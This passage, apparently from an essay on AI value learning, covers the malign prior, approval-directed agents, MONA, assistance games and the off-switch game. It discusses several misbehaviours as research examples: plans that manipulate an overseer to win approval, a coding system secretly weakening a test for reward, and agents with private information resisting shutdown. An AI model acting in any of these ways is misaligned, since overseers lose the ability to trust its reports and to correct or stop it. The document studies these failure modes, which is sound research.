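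The simplest program that fits the record might not model the person at all, a problem Christiano (2011) had already considered in *Hazards for formal specifications*. If the laws of the universe are short enough, the shortest program may simulate the whole universe and then pick out the person's actions. Such a program could reproduce the record perfectly without showing how the person would respond to anything else.

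*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes how beings in simulated universes could manipulate predictions made with the Solomonoff prior, which covers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. Some short programs simulate universes that contain intelligent beings. If those beings realise that someone is using the prior to make important decisions, they could run a simulation that matches the person's record and then changes the simulated person's behaviour to serve their own ends. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* describes an imagined civilisation called Adversaria that simulates important decision makers and intervenes just after they have made a decision, so more data from before the intervention wouldn't reveal the manipulation.

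This argument depends on a search through all possible programs, which no real system can carry out. It is therefore a much stronger objection to the 2012 definition, which requires such a search, than to a neural network trained on human behaviour. Christiano later said that other ideas had mostly superseded this part of the proposal.

#### Deliberation that goes astray

Even a perfect model of the person might reach a bad conclusion. One reader imagined spending the rest of his life in a box with a moral question, and thought that someone there might become mentally ill after the first ten years or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power would probably start by creating a very pleasant place to work and a community of colleagues, perhaps including copies of themselves.

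The reader pointed out that these early choices would influence all later ones, so small initial differences could lead to very different values. The person might also create an attractive companion and put off the problem indefinitely. Another participant thought that preventing a whole community's values from drifting was far too hard for one person.

Christiano added that people in this situation would soon realise they were hypothetical, which might change how much they think hypothetical people matter. If people's values are partly selfish, as another reader suggested, the modelled person might tell the AI to benefit the simulated people and ignore the real ones.

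If the outcome depends on details of the environment, *U* is still exactly defined, but the designer has partly chosen the answer by choosing *T*. Farah's hours of helping depended on her designer's choices in the same way. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the proposal replaces the question of what is right with the question of how long to run the simulation, and that people have no useful intuitions about the second question.

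#### A definition nobody can compute

A system may also be unable to learn anything useful from an exact definition. Suppose the designers specify the person using brain scans, but give the system only a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that is easy to calculate from the scans but infeasible to reverse. The definition now begins with an instruction to try every possible set of scans until one matches the hash. *U* is unchanged, and people who know where the hash came from can still tell that *U* probably gives torture a low value. But the system can't work this out from the definition unless it reverses the hash.

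Christiano had suggested that a system could borrow the models people use to predict one another, or ask people questions. The participant who invented the hash example objected that the system would first need a usable model of a person, and doubted that it could build one with its initial computing power, even from the unencrypted scans. It was also unclear what the system would ask, since nobody knows how to define "torture" formally.

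Until the system has some idea of what *U* favours, it has a reason to acquire resources but no reason to protect anyone. Some participants thought the system might destroy the world before learning that *U* counted against this. Another thought that a system clever enough to take over the world for the sake of *U* could probably work out that it should do so without destroying anything.

#### Shorter and more realistic deliberation

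Christiano's later versions stay closer to ordinary life. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, a person has two days to answer a question, during which they can consult *J*, a function that answers questions, as often as they like. If their answers always match *J*'s, further reflection leaves their views unchanged, and *J* represents their considered judgement. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such *J* exists if its answers can be random.

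There may be more than one consistent answer, however. Suppose Gita asks *J* how confident she should be that leaving is right, and *J* outputs *j*. If she averages *j* with her own estimate of 80%, her answer matches *J*'s only when *j* = 0.5*j* + 0.4, so *j* must be 80%. But if she trusts *J* completely and repeats its output, every value of *j* matches.

In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues replace the isolated thinker with a chain of people living in the real world. Each person is safe, understands a little more than the last, and chooses who should decide next. The AI system only has to keep everyone safe, acquire influence that would be useful for many purposes, and use it on people's behalf once they have worked out what they want. It doesn't have to predict what the people at the end of the chain will want.

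The people in the chain could still be manipulated in ways they can't detect. In the report's example, someone watches a ten-second advertisement and five years later decides to devote their life to making paperclips. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing this person with the people they would have become after watching other advertisements that looked just as harmless. If 999 of 1,000 such people would think making paperclips was a waste of a life, the system shouldn't give much weight to the one who disagrees.

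The most common outcome isn't always the right one. If most changes to the composition of the air slowly drove people mad, a system that considered many possible atmospheres would find that people stayed sane in only a few. Christiano and colleagues therefore want the system to favour conditions like those to which people are adapted. This is sensible, but it requires an assumption about when people reason well. That assumption is part of an error model, which the 2012 proposal avoided giving the AI system by leaving the modelled person to deal with mistakes.

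### Acting on predicted choices or approval

A system can also use predictions about a person's judgement today. *Indirect decision theory* starts from a utility function that scores each possible world by how good someone would judge it after reflection. To choose actions using this function, the system also needs a theory of what would happen if it took each one. Christiano suggested leaving such questions to people's judgement too, by having them evaluate the actions.

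In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed" agents. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. An imitative agent is simpler and does what it predicts the person would do. Approval is useful when people can recognise a good action but couldn't have thought of it or carried it out themselves.

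The main advantage is that engineers can check the predictions against the overseer's actual ratings, which is why Taylor thought this approach would be much easier than extracting values. The designers also don't need to decide which of the overseer's judgements are mistakes, or translate the overseer's concepts into the system's.

Christiano also expected errors to do less damage. If the overseer is apathetic and barely looks at the proposals, the agent will behave half-heartedly, but it won't vigorously pursue the wrong goal. An approval-directed agent will also change its own design, or accept a different overseer, if the current overseer approves.

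#### What the system gives up

An approval-directed agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and the overseer. In chess, it plays the moves that the overseer thinks are strong, even if it could find better ones. Clara wouldn't approve of switching to the safer pump unless somebody first taught her about bacteria.

An overseer's ratings also have to reflect how bad a mistake would be, as well as which action is best. Christiano imagined an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing. The agent believes the overseer knows whether the bridge is safe. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting only 0.01, so the agent drives. The overseer could prevent this by giving waiting a rating of 0.995 whether or not the bridge is safe.

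#### Plans that only look good

Selecting for approval can favour plans that mislead the overseer. Suppose one plan in a million is a disaster that would get the highest rating, perhaps because its description manipulates whoever reads it. A system that considers ten plans has a 0.001% chance of finding one. With a million plans the chance is 63%, and with ten million it is over 99.99%. More searching usually finds better plans, but beyond some point it makes a disaster almost certain.

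One answer is to search less, by asking for approval of single actions instead of long plans. Another is to make the overseer more capable than the process that generates proposals. In Christiano's method for this, iterated amplification, a person first oversees a weak system, then uses copies of it to help oversee a slightly stronger one, and so on.

The overseer also needs to know whatever the system knows about an action. Christiano gives the example of an agent choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. If the agent knows which box holds the diamond and the overseer doesn't, the overseer can't tell which choice to reward. Relying on approval avoids having to build a map between two sets of concepts in advance, but an overseer of a much more knowledgeable system still needs honest and understandable answers from it, as in the earlier example of the reporter and the vault.

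Developers can use approval to train a system as well as to choose its actions. In MONA, a 2025 method that David Lindner discussed with Filan on AXRP (2025), a system receives one reward at each step for the immediate result and another for how sensible people think the step is in the long run. Training encourages the system to maximise the sum of that step's rewards, without considering the rewards of later steps.

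Suppose a coding system could secretly weaken a test now, which would earn it a reward of 5 later, or write an honest test, which would earn it 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours weakening the test. If people would give weakening the test an approval reward of 0.2 and writing the honest test 0.6, MONA favours the honest test. MONA would also reject an excellent first step if nobody understood its purpose. It protects against schemes that take several steps, but not against a single step that people wrongly approve of.

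A system that imitates Alice or seeks her approval doesn't need a model of her errors, but it can still reproduce them. An imitator would copy her cake habit. An agent that seeks her approval might serve fruit, but only if she would prefer fruit on reflection. Designers have to decide how long she should think, what she should know and who should help her, and these decisions determine which of her mistakes the system copies.

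### Keeping several hypotheses and asking

A system can keep a probability distribution over what the person wants and treat their behaviour as evidence. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists three principles for such a system. The system's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Researchers call this interaction an assistance game, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The person and the system both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is.

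Suppose Hana is invited to speak at a conference. Her assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that she would like to, which would make accepting worth 10 units to her, and a 40% chance that she would hate it, which would make accepting worth −10. Asking her takes time worth 1 unit.

| What the assistant does | If she would like to speak | If she would hate it | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 10 | −10 | 2 |
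| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then do as she says | 9 | −1 | 5 |

If Hana's answer is always right, asking is best because the assistant then accepts only when she wants to speak. If her answer is right with probability *p*, the value of asking is 10*p* − 5, so asking beats accepting only if *p* is above 70%. The assistant therefore needs a model of her errors both to decide whether to ask and to interpret her answer.

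*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the further complication that the person's best action can depend on what the system currently believes, because the action also teaches the system something. The system's interpretation depends on the person's whole policy. For example, if Hana knows that her assistant treats silence as a yes, she will object to everything she dislikes, so her silence is good evidence of a yes. If she doesn't know this, her silence is much weaker evidence.

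#### Leaving the off switch alone

The same calculation can give a system a reason to let people switch it off. In the off-switch game, a robot can carry out an action, do nothing, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to stop it. If *u* is the action's value to the person, and the person stops it exactly when *u* is negative, then

E[max(*u*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*u*], 0)

The left-hand side is the expected value of letting the person decide, and the right-hand side is the best the robot can do alone. In Hana's case, the two sides would be 6 and 2 if she could decide without losing any time. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) concludes that help depends on staying uncertain about what the person wants, and recommends that a system also stay uncertain about the person's condition and how they interpret the situation.

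The argument is weaker when the system knows something the person doesn't. Suppose an action is worth 5 units but looks harmful to anyone without the system's information. If the system can't convey that information, the person will stop the action and get 0, so a system with exactly the person's goals would do better by acting without permission. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a 2025 analysis by Garber and colleagues, which found that private information can lead even aligned agents to resist being switched off.

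Until recently, assistance games were also too hard to solve except in very small settings. *The Oversight Game* describes AssistanceZero, introduced in 2025, as the first approach that scales. It provided effective help in the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, which shows that a system can handle an enormous number of hypotheses. But a Minecraft player's goal is a fairly definite thing to build, so the result gives little evidence about goals that people have trouble stating.

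#### When every hypothesis is wrong

Asking works only if the system's hypotheses include something close to the truth. Suppose Hana likes speaking near home but hates travelling abroad. Her assistant considers only two possibilities: she likes speaking and accepts 90% of invitations, or she dislikes it and accepts 10%. Of the next 20 invitations, she accepts all 16 that are local and refuses all 4 that are abroad.

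By Bayes' rule, each acceptance multiplies the odds that she likes speaking by 9, and each refusal divides them by 9. The 20 answers together multiply the odds by 9¹², or about 280 billion, so the assistant is now practically certain that she likes speaking. Another question would take 1 unit of her time and seems to have almost no chance of changing anything, so the assistant accepts the next invitation abroad without asking. The four refusals would not have alerted it to a problem, because someone who accepts 90% of invitations has a 13% chance of refusing at least four out of 20.

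A wrong error model can have the same effect. Suppose Hana hates speaking but finds it hard to refuse anyone, including her assistant. If the assistant assumes that each of her answers is independently 90% reliable, three yeses raise its confidence that she wants to speak from 60% to 99.9%. Asking more questions raises its confidence without improving its accuracy. The bounds on misspecification show how large such errors can be, and in this case the errors also remove the system's reason to accept correction.

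Designers can include more hypotheses and reserve some probability for "none of the above". That would make the assistant more cautious, but the assistant can't calculate the value of an action under a hypothesis that doesn't specify what Hana wants. The designers would have to add a rule for that case, such as asking her before doing anything new.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats an instruction to shut down as a part of the person's message separate from their preferences about actions. Preferences about one should not depend on preferences about the other. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one consideration to outweigh any amount of another, so obeying a shutdown command could take priority over any benefit from continuing. A system with this priority should obey even if it is wrongly certain about everything else,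 but it then obeys because of a rule its designers chose rather than because it is uncertain. *The Oversight Game* studies when a system should act alone and when people with limited time should check its work, without trying to infer preferences.

#### Comparing rival utility functions

Taylor noticed another problem with averaging over hypotheses. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number doesn't change which plans it favours, but it does change the function's influence on the average. Taylor called this influence the "loudness" of the possible preferences.

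Suppose Ivan has just retired, and a system estimates that he is equally likely to want to spend his savings on travel or leave them to his grandchildren. The table shows how much better each plan is than doing nothing.

| Plan | If he wants to travel | If he wants to leave money |
|---|---|---|
| Spend everything on travel | 10 | −2 |
| Spend most of it | 8 | 2 |
| Spend half | 6 | 6 |
| Save most of it | 2 | 8 |
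| Save everything | −2 | 10 |

Spending half has the highest average, 6. Multiplying the travel column by ten raises the average for spending everything to 49, compared with 33 for spending half, so the system would spend everything despite having learned nothing new about Ivan. His choices can show how he trades one trip against another if he wants to travel, but they don't provide a common unit for comparing that possibility with the other.

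The AI could instead hold a vote among the hypotheses, weighting each by its probability. This removes the problem of units, but if the travel hypothesis has a probability of 51%, it wins every vote. Taylor expected voting to work only when the likely hypotheses are clustered around an acceptable one.

Taylor thought a form of minimax was more promising. The system chooses a plan that does reasonably well under every hypothesis, and at least as well as shutting down. For Ivan, this rules out spending everything and saving everything, whatever the units. But the choice among the remaining plans can still depend on the units. In the original table, the plan with the highest worst result is to spend half, which gives 6 units under either hypothesis. If the travel column is ten times larger, it is to save most of the money, which gives at least 8.

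One reader suggested treating the hypotheses as imaginary people who bargain. Under the Nash bargaining solution, the best plan is the one with the largest product of gains over doing nothing. Spending half gives 6 × 6 = 36, while spending most and saving most each give 16. Multiplying one column by ten multiplies every product by ten, so spending half still wins. A weighted version uses the hypotheses' probabilities as exponents. If the travel hypothesis has an 80% probability, spending most of the money wins narrowly, with 8^0.8 × 2^0.2 ≈ 6.06 against 6 for spending half.

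Bargaining works without a common unit, but it ignores real differences in how much is at stake, so it would treat a mild wish to travel exactly like a desperate one. The result also depends on what counts as doing nothing, and leaving Ivan's savings alone isn't neutral if they are losing value.

Both minimax and bargaining fail if the list of hypotheses is too inclusive. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that anyone's behaviour fits a reward function *R* with one planner and −*R* with another. If the system keeps both hypotheses, any plan that is better than shutting down under *R* is worse than shutting down under −*R*, and vice versa. To help Ivan at all, the designers have to rule out the possibility that he wants the opposite of everything he appears to want, and they can't justify doing so from his behaviour.
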